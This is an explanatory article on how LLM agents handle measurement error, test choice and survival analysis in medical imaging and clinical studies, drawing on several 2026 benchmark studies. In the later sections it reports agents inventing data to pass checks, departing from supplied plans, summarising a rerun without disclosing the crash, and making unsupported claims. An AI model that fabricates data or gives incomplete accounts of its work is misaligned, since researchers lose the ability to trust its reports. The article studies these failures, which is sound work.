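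*Agentic Large Language Models for Training-Free Neuro-Radiological Image Analysis* (Erdur, Scholz and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the measurements themselves. It connected GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all since superseded, to 24 tools for brain MRI. The images stayed on local computers, and the language models received only text. Even the tool for verifying registration works by comparing the scans' headers.

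Each model's best set-up got 96% to 98% of the extracted values right for questions about a single scan, such as a tumour's volume or location, and 91% to 93% for questions about changes between visits. Judging whether a tumour had responded to treatment under standard rules was harder, and the best agents agreed with the expert rating in 26 of 30 cases.

The remaining errors had two sources. In one design, a lead agent called specialist agents as if they were tools, and the agents sometimes repeated skull-stripping on images that had already had it, which altered the images and made the later segmentation worse. Better planning can prevent this, and other designs mostly avoided it. But the best GPT-5.4 set-up made exactly the right tool calls in 64 workflows and still gave an imperfect answer in 17 of them. Erdur and colleagues attribute this limit to the tools. A smarter language model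 would get the same mask if it called the same segmentation network in the same way.

### Random error hides real effects

Suppose each recorded volume is the true volume plus a random error that averages zero and has nothing to do with the patient's group or true volume. Averaging over many patients cancels the errors, so the expected difference between the groups stays the same. The spread within each group grows, however, because the errors add their own variance. Reliability, written ρ, is the share of the recorded variance that is real:

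ρ = variance of true volumes / (variance of true volumes + variance of errors)

The recorded standard deviation is therefore the true one divided by √ρ. Since Cohen's d has the standard deviation in its denominator,

d_observed = d × √ρ

If a structure's true volume differs by 5 mL between patients and controls, with a standard deviation of 10 mL in each group, then d = 0.5. If the masks add errors with a standard deviation of about 6.5 mL, reliability is 100/(100 + 43), or 0.7. The recorded standard deviation rises to about 12 mL and d falls to 0.42.

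The number of patients needed per group for 80% power is roughly 16/d², which rises from 64 to about 90 in this example. A study that enrolled 64 per group assuming perfect masks would have about 65% power. An agent that calculates power from patient counts and an assumed true effect, as VERITAS does, misses this loss of power.

Researchers estimate reliability by measuring the same people more than once and computing an intraclass correlation. *HippoMamba* (2026), which presents a network for measuring the hippocampus, uses two versions of this correlation. The consistency version ignores a constant offset between measurements, so a method that reads 2 mL too high every time can still score perfectly. The absolute-agreement version counts the offset as error. Scanning people twice on one machine with one network likewise reveals random error but not a mistake that the network repeats.

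Averaging repeated measurements helps if their errors are independent. If one scan has a reliability of 0.7, the average of two has a reliability of 0.82. The gain can be smaller in practice, as in the ultrasound study *Real‐time gestational‐age estimation at 11–13 weeks using artificial intelligence*, where averaging two AI measurements cut the mean error only from 2.1 to 2.0 days. Those figures come from a conventional analysis, which treated the sonographer's measurement as exact. A statistical model that allowed for error in the sonographer's measurement lowered the estimated error of a single AI measurement to 1.8 days.

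The √ρ formula applies when the volume is the outcome. When it is the predictor, as in "larger tumours shorten survival", the same kind of error shrinks a simple linear regression slope to ρ times its true value, and it also shrinks the effects estimated by survival models. But *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) proves that the bias from using a model's predictions as a regressor need not follow this classical pattern.

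Classical error widens the spread of recorded volumes, but segmentation networks can narrow it. *Investigating Demographic Bias in Brain MRI Segmentation* (2025) measured the nucleus accumbens, a small structure involved in reward, with models each trained on a single demographic group. Most of them produced a narrower spread than manual masks did. One explanation is that the networks pulled unusual anatomy towards the average, in which case the error depends on the true volume. Manual masks also showed differences in volume by sex and by race. The sex difference remained after automatic segmentation, but the race difference disappeared with most of the models.

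### Error that differs between groups creates effects

Now suppose the disease has no effect on the structure's volume, but one of two scanners adds 2 mL to every measurement. The hospital used that scanner for 80% of the patients and 20% of the controls. The average bias is 1.6 mL among patients and 0.4 mL among controls, so the recorded averages differ by

2 mL × (0.80 − 0.20) = 1.2 mL

With 200 people per group and a standard deviation of 4 mL, the standard error of the difference is 4 × √(2/200), or 0.4 mL. A difference of 1.2 mL gives a test statistic of 1.2/0.4 = 3.0 and a p-value of about 0.003. Every line of code is correct, and rerunning it gives the same result.

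A larger cohort makes this worse. With 1,000 people per group, random error would matter less, but the false difference would still be 1.2 mL and the test statistic would rise to 6.7. The same bias can also hide a real effect. If the disease shrank the structure by 1.2 mL, the recorded averages would be equal.

If the dataset records which scanner each person was scanned on, the agent can adjust for the scanner like any other confounder. This works here because both scanners were used on people from both groups. It would fail if each scanner had been used on only one group.

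Some errors come from the disease itself, so adjusting for the scanner doesn't remove them. Multiple sclerosis leaves lesions that look dark on the scans FreeSurfer uses. According to *FreeSurfer-Based MRI Volumetry Reveals Thalamic and Hippocampal Atrophy*, these lesions can shift the boundaries FreeSurfer draws around nearby structures. The shift can make volumes too large or too small, depending on how the program classifies the lesion. Healthy controls don't have these lesions, so their volumes don't contain this error.

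The choice of software can then decide the answer. *A Case for Automated Segmentation of MRI Data in Neurodegenerative Diseases* compared five programs with manual masks in GM1 gangliosidosis, a rare inherited disease that destroys nerve cells. With manual masks, both patient groups had significantly smaller brains than controls:

| Method | Late-infantile patients vs controls | Juvenile patients vs controls |
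|---|---|---|
| Manual | Significant (p = 0.005) | Significant (p = 0.010) |
| volBrain | Significant | Significant |
| SPM | Significant | Significant |
| headreco | Significant | Not significant |
| FreeSurfer | Not significant | Significant |
| FSL | Not significant | Not significant |

The comparisons included only 14 and 21 people, so a small change in a few volumes could move a result across the threshold. The table doesn't prove that FSL is generally worse. Among controls, FSL's volumes tracked the manual ones closely, with a linear fit to the manual volumes explaining 91% of the variation in FSL's (R² = 0.91). In late-infantile patients, only volBrain had an R² above 0.90. A program validated on healthy brains may therefore be less reliable on the patients being studied.

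### The expert-mask comparison in VERITAS

Stoffl and colleagues instruct the agent that interprets the imaging results to assume that the masks are adequate. They do this because a new dataset normally has no expert masks to score against, and an agent that required a score would call everything inconclusive. The agent may still discuss technical problems such as motion, but it has no measure of mask quality, and the system treats each volume as exact. Stoffl and colleagues leave segmentation uncertainty to future work.

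When expert masks replaced the automatic ones in a test with the local models, evidence-label accuracy (the share of runs whose computed label matched the reference) fell from 63.4% to 46.9%, which at face value suggests that better masks made the analysis worse.

The fall of 16.5 percentage points probably reflects problems in the code rather than mask quality, because the reference labels come from the same expert masks. Correct code applied to those masks should reproduce the reference statistics almost exactly, apart from differences in the choice of test. A run must save complete and valid statistics to earn a correct label, and Stoffl and colleagues suggest that the different data format of the expert masks may have caused some difficulty. Verdict accuracy, which doesn't require a complete statistics file, rose from 71.4% to 77.2%.

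Most of the fall came from the brain-tumour dataset, where accuracy dropped from 36.7% to 13.0%. Stoffl and colleagues list 30 testable hypotheses for this dataset, and 22 of them involve a tumour measurement, so a loading problem could have affected most of it. This seems to conflict with their description of most of the hypotheses as driven by patient records, which would make the masks nearly irrelevant.

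Equal scores wouldn't have shown that the automatic masks were good either, because many hypotheses in the benchmark concern differences so large that moderate mask errors can't change the label. To isolate the effect of the masks, a tester could run one fixed script on both sets of masks and compare each group's volumes and the resulting effect sizes.

### Looking at the masks

Visual quality control means displaying each mask over its scan and checking that it covers the right structure. This catches gross failures, which can be common. *Volume-based bias in automated measurements of lateral ventricle and hippocampal volumes* cites a study of ageing and Alzheimer's disease in which 7.5% of FreeSurfer's hippocampus masks were visibly wrong. At that rate, a cohort of 200 people, with 400 hippocampi, would have about 30 bad masks.

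Simple rules can find the worst cases first. *Population-Scale Segmentation of Penile Tissue in DIXON MRI using Deep Learning* (2026) ran a network on 34,412 people from UK Biobank and reviewed every case with a volume of zero. In all of them, the organ lay outside the image because of the scanner's positioning or a fault in joining the image sections. An organ that is only half inside the image is harder to find automatically, because its measured volume may look normal.

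Reviewers of a large cohort may have time to check only a random sample of masks. If they check 60 and find no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%, since at that rate a sample of 60 would contain no failures about once in 20 times. Reviewers should not know which masks come from patients and which from controls. Otherwise they might reject unusual masks more readily in one group, which would introduce the kind of bias the review is meant to detect.

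An agent could do part of this work by rendering the overlays as pictures and passing them to a model that can read images. VERITAS and the system of Erdur and colleagues are designed to work mainly through text, but newer models may make that unnecessary. Visual inspection will still miss some errors. On a roughly spherical structure of 50 mL, a bias of 2 mL moves the boundary by 0.3 mm, less than a third of a typical 1 mm voxel, and neither a person nor a model can be expected to see that on an overlay.

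### Correcting an average with a few expert masks

To find a small bias, someone has to measure some of the patients in a better way. An expert can outline the structure for a random subsample, and the analyst can compare the two volumes for each person. Using only the expert volumes would avoid the network's bias but waste most of the cohort. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a method that uses both. For an average volume, the estimate is

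corrected mean = λ × (mean network volume in people without expert masks) + mean of (expert volume − λ × network volume) in people with both

With λ = 1, the estimate is the network's average plus the expert's average correction. With λ = 0, it uses only the expert data. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), which applies the method to human annotations rather than scans, explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the predictions are biased. A well-chosen λ makes the estimate at least as precise as one from the expert data alone.

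In the scanner example, suppose the true average is 50 mL in both groups, and an expert outlines the structure for 40 randomly chosen people in each group of 200. With λ = 1, and ignoring chance variation, the calculation looks like this:

| | Patients | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Mean network volume, 160 people | 51.6 mL | 50.4 mL |
| Mean expert minus network volume, 40 people | −1.6 mL | −0.4 mL |
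| Corrected mean | 50.0 mL | 50.0 mL |

The false difference disappears without the analyst needing to know that a scanner caused it. The correction must be calculated separately for each group, because pooling all 80 expert masks would give everybody the same correction of −1.0 mL and leave the 1.2 mL difference in place.

Correcting the bias widens the confidence interval. If the differences between expert and network volumes have a standard deviation of 1.3 mL, the standard error in each group is √(4²/160 + 1.3²/40), or 0.38 mL. The standard error of the difference between groups is 0.53 mL, compared with 0.40 mL for the biased analysis and 0.89 mL for the 80 expert masks alone. With the network's volumes, 40 expert masks per group give the same precision as about 113 expert masks per group without them.

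The method requires expert masks from a random sample of the scans. If experts outline only the suspicious-looking ones, the analyst will measure the bias in those scans rather than in the whole cohort. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the predictions must be independent of the data used for the correction. If the network was trained on the same patients' masks, its output will match the experts' masks unusually closely, and the analyst will underestimate its errors. Analysts of public datasets should check for this, since developers often train networks on public data.

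Expert masks also contain errors. In *Human and AI collaboration for pulmonary nodule segmentation* (2026), a senior radiologist's manual masks of lung nodules had a Dice score of 85%. Dice is twice the overlap between two masks divided by their combined size, so masks with the same score can have different volume errors. Two masks of 1,000 voxels that share 850 have a Dice of 85% and equal volumes. A mask that lies inside a 1,000-voxel reference and covers 739 of its voxels also has a Dice of 85%, but its volume is 26% too small. Prediction-powered inference recovers the result that expert masks of the whole cohort would have given, including any bias the experts share.

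Researchers planning such a study can calculate in advance how many expert labels they need. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the formulas, and its examples include close-up images of skin lesions. The original method also covers quantiles and the coefficients of linear and logistic regression. For survival studies, *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* (2026) corrects hazard ratios using accuracy figures supplied by whoever extracted the data. It works with variables that AI extracted from text, so using it for tumour volumes would require new validation.

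An agent can draw the random sample, request the masks and apply the formula, but it can't replace the expert, because a second automatic mask may contain the same mistake as the first.

### Carrying uncertainty into the result

Several recent methods attach a range to each patient's measurement instead of correcting the group average. Conformal prediction sets this range using calibration patients who have expert masks. If the network's volume is within 6 mL of the expert's for 90% of these patients, then a range of 6 mL either side of the network's volume should contain the expert volume for about 90% of new patients. A small adjustment for the size of the calibration set makes this a guarantee, provided the new patients resemble the calibration patients.

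*COMPASS* (2025) narrows such ranges by using the segmentation network's internal features, and was tested on skin lesions and anatomical structures. *Efficient Conformal Volumetry for Template-Based Segmentation* (2026) narrows them for volumes measured by fitting a labelled template to each scan. *ConRad* (2026) extends the idea to measurements of shape and texture.

These ranges are more useful to a doctor judging one patient than in a cohort comparison, because the basic guarantee holds only on average over everyone. A method with 90% coverage overall could cover 98% of controls and 82% of patients, and the errors among the patients could all be in the same direction.

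*CUTE-MRI* (2025) generates 20 plausible reconstructions of an accelerated scan, segments each one and uses the spread of the 20 resulting volumes as its uncertainty estimate. All 20 reconstructions pass through the same segmentation network, so the spread doesn't include that network's bias. Running several segmentation programs avoids this dependence on one network. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026) measures how much such programs disagree on each scan and tests whether the disagreement helps to classify Alzheimer's disease.

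An analyst can also exclude the most uncertain measurements. *UNSURF* (2025) tried this with cortical thickness in ADNI, and the difference between people with Alzheimer's disease and healthy people grew as more of the uncertain data was excluded. The √ρ formula predicts this growth when reliability improves. But a larger effect isn't necessarily more accurate. If uncertain scans come mostly from patients who moved a lot or had unusual anatomy, excluding them changes which patients the study describes. An agent should fix the exclusion threshold before it sees the effect, and report how many people it removed from each group.

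An easier check requires no expert. *Midsagittal Corpus Callosum Parameterization* (2026), a study of the fibre bundle that joins the two halves of the brain, shrinks and enlarges every mask and recomputes the group effect sizes. An agent could easily add this step to its script. But changing everyone's masks equally would barely change the false 1.2 mL scanner difference. To detect that kind of error, the agent should alter the masks in only one group and report how far the boundary must move before the result disappears. For the 1.2 mL difference, that distance is about 0.2 mm.

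## Choosing the test and writing the statistical code

Once the agent has a table with one row per patient and a measurement in each row, it chooses a statistical test, writes a script to run it and saves the result. Language models now make few mistakes in the calculation itself. Most documented errors are in the code that selects patients and variables, and many come from survival studies, which need more of this code than simple comparisons do.

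### From outcome to test

The type of outcome narrows the choice of test:

| Outcome | Example | Usual tests |
|---|---|---|
| A measurement in two groups | Ejection fraction in patients and controls | t-test, Mann-Whitney U test |
| Two measurements in the same people | Height and ventricle volume | Pearson or Spearman correlation |
| Yes or no | Whether a tumour carries a mutation | Chi-square test, logistic regression |
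| Time until an event | Survival after diagnosis | Log-rank test, Cox regression |

The choice of test within a row depends on the data. A t-test compares averages, which a few extreme values can distort. The Mann-Whitney test compares ranks, so the largest tumour gets the same rank however large it is. VERITAS prompts its coding agent to run the planned test, switch only if the data violate that test's assumptions, and explain any switch in writing.

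These models can now easily run a test that someone else has chosen. Strale, German and colleagues (2026), in *SPSS 31.0 Versus GPT-5.5*, compared GPT-5.5 with a standard statistics package on thirteen procedures, using clinical and teaching datasets rather than scans. Each prompt named the test and the variables. Most results were identical. The rest, including some Cox regression estimates, differed slightly, but the differences didn't change any conclusions.

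Agents do worse when they have to choose the method. Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-R1*, built a benchmark of 425 tasks from economics, biology and medicine, again without imaging. The agent receives a question and a table, picks a method, and reports a p-value and whether the result is significant. The hard tasks involve methods such as Cox regression or data with deliberately added problems. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026 and since superseded, scored as follows:

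| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Right decision on significance | 92.9% | 58.3% |
| Right decision and a p-value close to the reference | 64.7% | 30.5% |

A coin toss would get about half the decisions right. The definition of "close" is fairly generous. If the reference p-value is 0.04, a reported 0.02 counts as close but 0.005 does not. Some of the mismatches may come from defensible alternative methods, but at least one does not. In a task on whether tumours with more mutations also have a higher share of cancer cells, GPT-5.4 identified a few extreme outliers but still ran an ordinary linear regression. It reported a significant association that a rank-based test did not find.

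Miao and colleagues also examined the 213 tasks that their small model, Fisher-R1-7B, failed. In 78 of them it specified the wrong statistical model or study design, and in 65 it mishandled problems in the data. They found no case in which the patients, variables and statistical model were right but the p-value was wrong.

### Running the code and trying again

An agent rarely writes a complete analysis in one attempt. For example, its script might refer to a column called "survival_time" when the column in the dataset is named "survival_days". The program stops with an error message that identifies the missing column. The agent then prints the list of columns, corrects the name and runs the script again.

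VERITAS adds a second check after the code runs. The script has to save a results file with the name of the test, the p-value, the effect size, the sample sizes and the variables tested. An ordinary program checks this file, and if something is missing or doesn't match the plan, it reports the problem to the agent, which revises the code.

This loop works well on errors that produce a message. Survival analysis offers many ways to make errors that don't.

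### Survival analysis and the Cox model

Survival data are incomplete because some patients are still alive when the study ends or when they leave it. Suppose a study follows ten patients with brain tumours. Two die in the first year. Three of the other eight then move away, and one of the remaining five dies in the second year. The three who moved are censored, which means they lived for at least a year but nobody knows how much longer.

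The Kaplan-Meier method uses each patient for as long as the study observed them. It multiplies the share who survived each period:

8/10 × 4/5 = 0.64

A script that deletes the censored patients gives 4/7, or 0.57, and one that counts them as deaths gives 4/10, or 0.40. All three versions run without an error message. The mistake can be large in real data too, because 161 of the 378 glioma patients in the MGMT analysis had no recorded death.

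To adjust for covariates, researchers usually use Cox regression. It models the hazard, which is the rate of death at a given moment among patients who are still alive:

hazard at time t = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is a baseline hazard that all patients share, each x is a variable such as age, and exp(β) is the hazard ratio for a one-unit increase in that variable. The calculation doesn't need h₀(t). At each death, it compares the patient who died with everyone still under observation. If three patients are still under observation and one has a trait that doubles the hazard, the model gives that patient a 2/(2 + 1 + 1), or 50%, chance of being the one who died. The software searches for the values of β that make the actual sequence of deaths most likely. If the script drops a patient by mistake, that patient is missing from all of these comparisons.

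The size of a hazard ratio depends on the predictor's unit. If each extra millilitre of tumour multiplies the hazard by 1.01, the same effect expressed per ten millilitres is a hazard ratio of 1.01¹⁰, or about 1.10.

Cox regression also assumes that each hazard ratio stays constant during follow-up (the proportional-hazards assumption). An operation that raises the risk of death for a month and lowers it afterwards violates this assumption. Cox regression would still give a single hazard ratio, perhaps close to 1, that hides both effects. Analysts usually test the assumption with Schoenfeld residuals. At each death, the residual is the difference between the dead patient's value of a variable and the value expected under the model. A trend in these residuals over time means that the effect is changing.

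The GPT-5.2 agents in VERITAS planned this check in their published MGMT run. The run gave a hazard ratio of 0.712 (95% confidence interval 0.532 to 0.954, p = 0.023). The Schoenfeld test gave p = 0.277 for MGMT, so there was no clear sign that its effect changed over time. A reader can check the p-value of 0.023 by hand. On the logarithmic scale, the estimate is −0.340 and the width of the interval implies a standard error of 0.149. Dividing the estimate by its standard error gives −2.28, which corresponds to p = 0.023.

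The errors below also involve the counting-process format and concordance. Analysts use the counting-process format for variables that change during follow-up, such as the number of treatments so far. It splits each patient's follow-up into intervals, with one row for each. Concordance measures how well a survival model ranks patients by risk. It is the share of comparable pairs in which the patient with the higher predicted risk has the event first, so random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

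### Twenty-seven runs against a published study

The most detailed test of an agent on this kind of analysis used clinical records, not scans. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) drew on a published study of 7,802 eyes treated at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The patients received repeated injections into the eye for neovascular age-related macular degeneration, in which abnormal blood vessels damage the centre of the retina. The original researchers had released their data and code, so every number had a reference answer.

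The study had three outcomes, all based on how many letters an eye could read on a chart: the time until it could read at least 70, how long it stayed at that level, and the time until it fell to 35 or fewer.

The agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. Wu and colleagues ran it between February and July 2026 in three modes. Chat is an ordinary conversation, Code writes files and runs programs on the user's computer, and Cowork has the most freedom, including the choice of programming language. They also gave it three levels of guidance:

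- the data alone, with a request for research questions;
- the three outcomes, with a request to write an analysis plan and carry it out;
- a finished analysis plan to carry out.

Three repeats of each combination made 27 runs. Nine of them only proposed questions. Of the 18 that attempted an analysis, 17 finished.

The Kaplan-Meier results were almost the same in all the completed runs. The median time to reach 70 letters, for example, was 2.03 or 2.04 years. The Cox models were less reliable. The table shows the number of eyes in the first analysis and the hazard ratio for reading five more letters at the start of treatment. A ratio above 1 means eyes with better starting vision reached 70 letters sooner.

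| | Eyes | Hazard ratio per five letters |
|---|---|---|
| Published analysis | 5,978 | 1.434 |
| Agent's own plan, Chat | 5,794 in all three runs | about 1.44 in two runs, one crash |
| Agent's own plan, Code | 5,794 in all three runs | about 1.44 in all three |
| Agent's own plan, Cowork | 5,978, 5,978 and 5,794 | 1.427, 1.329 and 1.427 |
| Supplied plan, Chat | 5,978 in all three runs | 1.260, 1.219 and 1.430 |
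| Supplied plan, Code | 5,978 in all three runs | 1.264, 1.436 and 1.430 |
| Supplied plan, Cowork | 5,978 and 5,809, one failed run | 1.433 and 1.261 |

When the agent wrote its own plan, every Chat and Code run and one Cowork run lost the same 184 eyes, 3% of the cohort. Wu and colleagues trace this to a strict inequality, which excludes cases exactly on the boundary. The loss barely affected the hazard ratio. Five of these runs reported it as 1.075 per letter, or about 1.44 per five letters, which is almost equal to the published value. Checking only the hazard ratio would therefore have missed the error, and repeating the run in the same mode would have reproduced it.

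Supplying the plan mostly fixed the cohort, but all eight completed runs included the number of injections in the Cox model, even though the plan said to leave it out and gave a reason. In four runs, the hazard ratio was still within half a percent of the published one. In the other four, it fell to between 1.22 and 1.26. At the lowest value, the estimated increase in the rate of reaching 70 letters associated with five extra letters was 22% instead of 43%.

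One of those four runs, in Cowork mode, used Python instead of R and split the follow-up into 83,088 rows, compared with 35,949 in the reference. Its concordance was 0.867 instead of the correct 0.749, which would have looked like a better model without the reference. The run also reversed the direction of an effect for the second outcome, and its summary described better starting vision as "paradoxically" linked to a shorter period of good vision.

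None of the runs tested the proportional-hazards assumption, though one mentioned it in a plan. When Wu and colleagues later asked for diagnostic checks, 17 of 18 runs carried them out. Their paper describes these checks as tests of proportional hazards in one place and as checks for overlapping covariates in another. The agent seems to have skipped the checks earlier because it wasn't asked to do them, more than because it couldn't. The GPT-5.2 example above suggests that the omission is not universal.

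The omission mattered because several variables in the published model violate the assumption. The published code also ignored the grouping of eyes by patient, although two eyes of one person are not independent. Because the study measures agreement with an expert analysis, a run that matched this reference perfectly would have reproduced these flaws.

The model could recall the published cohort size and hazard ratio when asked without any files, but its scripts still produced 5,794 eyes and, in one run, a ratio of 1.329, so the results came from the code rather than from memory. The error rates may not carry over to other settings, because they come from one model and one dataset that was already clean.

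Wu and colleagues sorted the errors by the step at which they arose. The table follows their classification, with checks based partly on their suggestions:

| Step | Error | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the plan | Vague wording | The injection count "may be used" as a covariate | State for each variable whether the model includes it |
| Writing the plan | The same gaps in every repeat | All three Code plans were vague about the scale for vision | Compare with a plan from another mode |
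| From plan to code | Script departs from plan | The plan treats vision as a number, the script as categories | Compare the model formula with the plan |
| From plan to code | Wrong cohort boundary | 184 lost eyes | Write out each inequality and count patients after each filter |
| From plan to code | Change of programming language | Inflated concordance | Fix the language and count the rows |
| From plan to code | No check of assumptions | Untested proportional hazards | Require the test in the plan |
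| From code to text | Undisclosed rerun | The summary describes a corrected script, not the one that crashed | Match the summary to the log |
| From code to text | Wrong result explained away | The "paradoxical" effect of good vision | Ask a clinician whether the direction makes sense |
| From code to text | Unsupported claim | One drug declared superior, contrary to the published study | Compare the claim with the reference statistics |

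### Why good plans did not produce good code

The agent chose suitable methods in all nine plans, and some of the plans were excellent. The most precise plan, from Chat, specified entering vision in the model per five letters and leaving out the injection count. Its script instead divided vision into categories and crashed. The most detailed Cowork plan also excluded the injection count, but its script included it, which produced the ratio of 1.329. The least specific Cowork plan led to the right number of eyes and a ratio of 1.427.

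The nine runs show that a good plan is weak evidence of a good analysis, but they are too few to show that plan quality has no effect on code quality. Wu and colleagues suggest that language models produce prose and code by distinct processes, or that the plan gets lost in a long context. A simpler explanation is that nothing forced the script to follow the plan. A plan can leave out whether a cutoff value is itself included, but the code has to use either "greater than" or "greater than or equal to", so the agent makes a decision that the plan's reader never sees.

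Exclusions are particularly easy to miss when turning a plan into code. A reader can check that the code includes a planned variable such as age by looking for it, but when the plan excludes the injection count, the correct code has nothing to find, and a script that wrongly includes the count still runs. Wu and colleagues observe that the agent copied what the plan described more reliably than it left out what the plan excluded.

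For the same reason, a run without errors is weak evidence that the analysis is correct. Code crashes when it attempts something impossible, such as reading a column that doesn't exist, but it can drop 184 eyes or add a covariate without crashing. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) found the same problem when models prepared data from long-running studies rather than scans. The scripts of the weakest model, Ministral 3 14B, ran without warnings and produced variables that looked well formed, but a recoding error changed one coefficient in an income regression from −£38.64 to +£10.60. Data prepared by the best model, Gemma 4 31B, gave the correct coefficient in all six regressions.

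### Where VERITAS runs fail

VERITAS provides similar evidence from imaging data. Stoffl and colleagues report how many runs passed the automatic checks in each phase. In the statistics phase, a run passes if its results file has the right structure, its code used no synthetic data and its sample sizes are valid. The last three rows show how often the resulting statistics led to the correct evidence label.

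| | GPT-5.2 | Local models |
|---|---|---|
| Passed planning | 98.0% | 97.3% |
| Passed segmentation | 100% | 97.8% |
| Passed statistics | 95.7% | 85.1% |
| Correct label, all testable hypotheses | 70.0% | 63.4% |
| Correct label, comparisons of one imaging measurement | 90.4% | 87.0% |
| Correct label, models with covariates | 16.0% | 30.0% |

Statistics was the weakest phase for both sets of models. Nearly all of the failures in this phase with GPT-5.2 came from badly structured results files, while more than half of those with the local models involved invented data.

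The number of times a model runs code is a poor indicator of whether it is having trouble. In the statistics phase, GPT-5.2 ran code 4.9 times on average for the heart dataset and 6.4 times for the brain-tumour dataset, with a maximum of 17. The less accurate local models averaged 1.7 and 3.7. Stoffl and colleagues explain that GPT-5.2 used many of the extra runs to add plots, check distributions and refine the covariates, while the smaller models stopped earlier.

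Accuracy depends heavily on the type of analysis. To compare one imaging measurement, such as ejection fraction, an agent only has to define two groups and run a test. For the adjusted MGMT analysis, it has to write a script that restricts the cohort to grade 4, codes deaths and censored patients correctly, converts the extent of surgery to numbers, fits the model and reports the coefficient for MGMT instead of the one for age. An agent that got each of these five steps right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would get all five right only 59% of the time. When the local models tested one hypothesis of each type 100 times, they succeeded in 95 of the ejection-fraction runs but only 68 of the MGMT runs.

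The 16% and 30% come from five hypotheses, four of which use Cox regression. With GPT-5.2, the majority verdict was correct for all four Cox hypotheses, but the most common evidence label was "invalid", meaning that the agents left no statistics the evaluation software could use. The low scores show that a reader usually couldn't confirm the answer from the results file. Some of those analyses may have been sound but badly saved, so the models may have got the Cox regression itself wrong less than 84% of the time.

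### What a retry loop selects for

A loop that retries until a check passes selects for results that pass that check. Suppose each script has a 50% chance of being right, a 30% chance of crashing and a 20% chance of running with a wrong result. If the agent starts afresh after every crash, 71% of the final results will be right and 29% wrong. The loop removes the crashes but leaves the ratio of right to wrong results unchanged at five to two.

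Real agents read the error message, so they may do better or worse than this. After a message about missing values, an agent might find the correct column, or it might delete every patient with a missing value, which stops the error but changes the cohort. Both repairs pass a check that only tests whether the sample size is valid.

The goal given to an agent can change how well its models are calibrated. In *Auto-MD-bench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) had agents running on Qwen3.8 Flash build prediction models from clinical tables, without scans. On a diabetes task, agents told to maximise the AUC produced models with an average calibration error, the gap between predicted and observed risk, of 0.172. The AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it can be high even when the predicted risks are inaccurate. When Zhou and colleagues added calibration to the goal, the error fell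 to 0.016 and the AUC stayed about the same.

A format check can also reject good work. A validator halted the IDH run after six failed attempts because the results file didn't match the plan on tumour grade, but Stoffl and colleagues judged the code statistically valid.

Yet the Moorfields runs lacked a comparison of this kind. A program that compared the variables in each Cox model with a list in the supplied plan could have stopped all eight runs that included the injection count. The program would need to read the variables from the fitted model, because an agent that lists the variables itself can leave one out.

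A tester could also check that the script does what was intended by running it on a small invented table with a known hazard ratio, censored patients and patients exactly on every cut-off. This would expose a reversed censoring code or a wrong inequality before the script was run on real data. It would not show whether the plan set the right cut-off.

### Results from newer models

Late-2026 models do better on clinical statistics, although none of the studies below repeats the Moorfields test. Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol to reproduce 20 published papers based on a US cancer registry, which contains patient records but no scans. It reproduced 77.4% of 2,190 claims, usually to within 5%. In a study of survival with bone cancer, it reproduced 187 of 188 claims.

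Most of the failures had causes outside the agent's control, such as data that are no longer available. Liu and colleagues attribute 48 of the 420 unreproduced claims to the agent, about 2% of all the claims tested. In 25 of these 48, the agent departed from the published method or comparison, and in 13 it used the wrong cohort. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the same types of error much more often.

However, the agent had the published paper, which gives the results as well as the methods. This made the task easier than analyzing a new study, which has no published results to check against. For example, an agent that gets 5,794 patients when the paper reports 5,978 can detect the discrepancy and look for the missing patients.

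Liu and colleagues came closer to that situation in another experiment. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 a research question based on each paper and let them choose their own methods. None of the 39 comparable reports contradicted the paper's central conclusion. This is encouraging, but GPT-5.6 Sol was also the judge, and it compared conclusions, not code, so it would have missed the loss of the 184 eyes.

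*HealthAgentBench* (2026) includes even newer models, but it tests prediction instead of hypothesis testing. The agents had to predict survival times for patients with five types of cancer. To pass, they had to beat two standard methods, one of them Cox regression, on concordance and on two measures of prediction accuracy. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 passed all five tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 passed three. Each model had only one attempt per task. Every submission beat both standard methods on concordance, so a test of concordance alone would have missed the failures on the other two measures.

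Prediction tasks are also easier to verify, because the tester can compare each prediction with what happened to the patient. A hazard ratio from a hypothesis test can't be checked this way, so someone still has to examine the cohort and the statistical model. Small decisions about either can matter, even with a recent LLM. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol try alternative analyses of the bone-cancer study, it replaced the registry's category for bone tumours with a range of site codes. This added 3,974 records and made two non-significant differences in mortality significant. The script ran correctly, but an expert who checked the database and its manuals judged the new cohort less defensible than the original.

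## Rules for turning a p-value into a conclusion

A study of whether a disease shrinks the hippocampus can conclude that it does, that it doesn't, or that the data are inconclusive, but a p-value of 0.20 doesn't by itself determine which conclusion is right. The disease may have no effect, or it may have one that the study missed because it had too few patients or too much variation between them. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, give the example of two small groups whose heart rates differ with p = 0.28. The data can't rule out a difference of more than three beats per minute, so they don't support the claim that heart rate "did not differ". Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them based the claim on a non-significant result.

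Imaging studies are prone to this mistake because even a large dataset can shrink to a few patients once a hypothesis specifies a subgroup. The UCSF glioma dataset has 501 patients, but one VERITAS hypothesis compares grade 2 and 3 tumours with and without a chromosome change called 1p/19q codeletion. That comparison has only 13 patients with the change and 86 without it.

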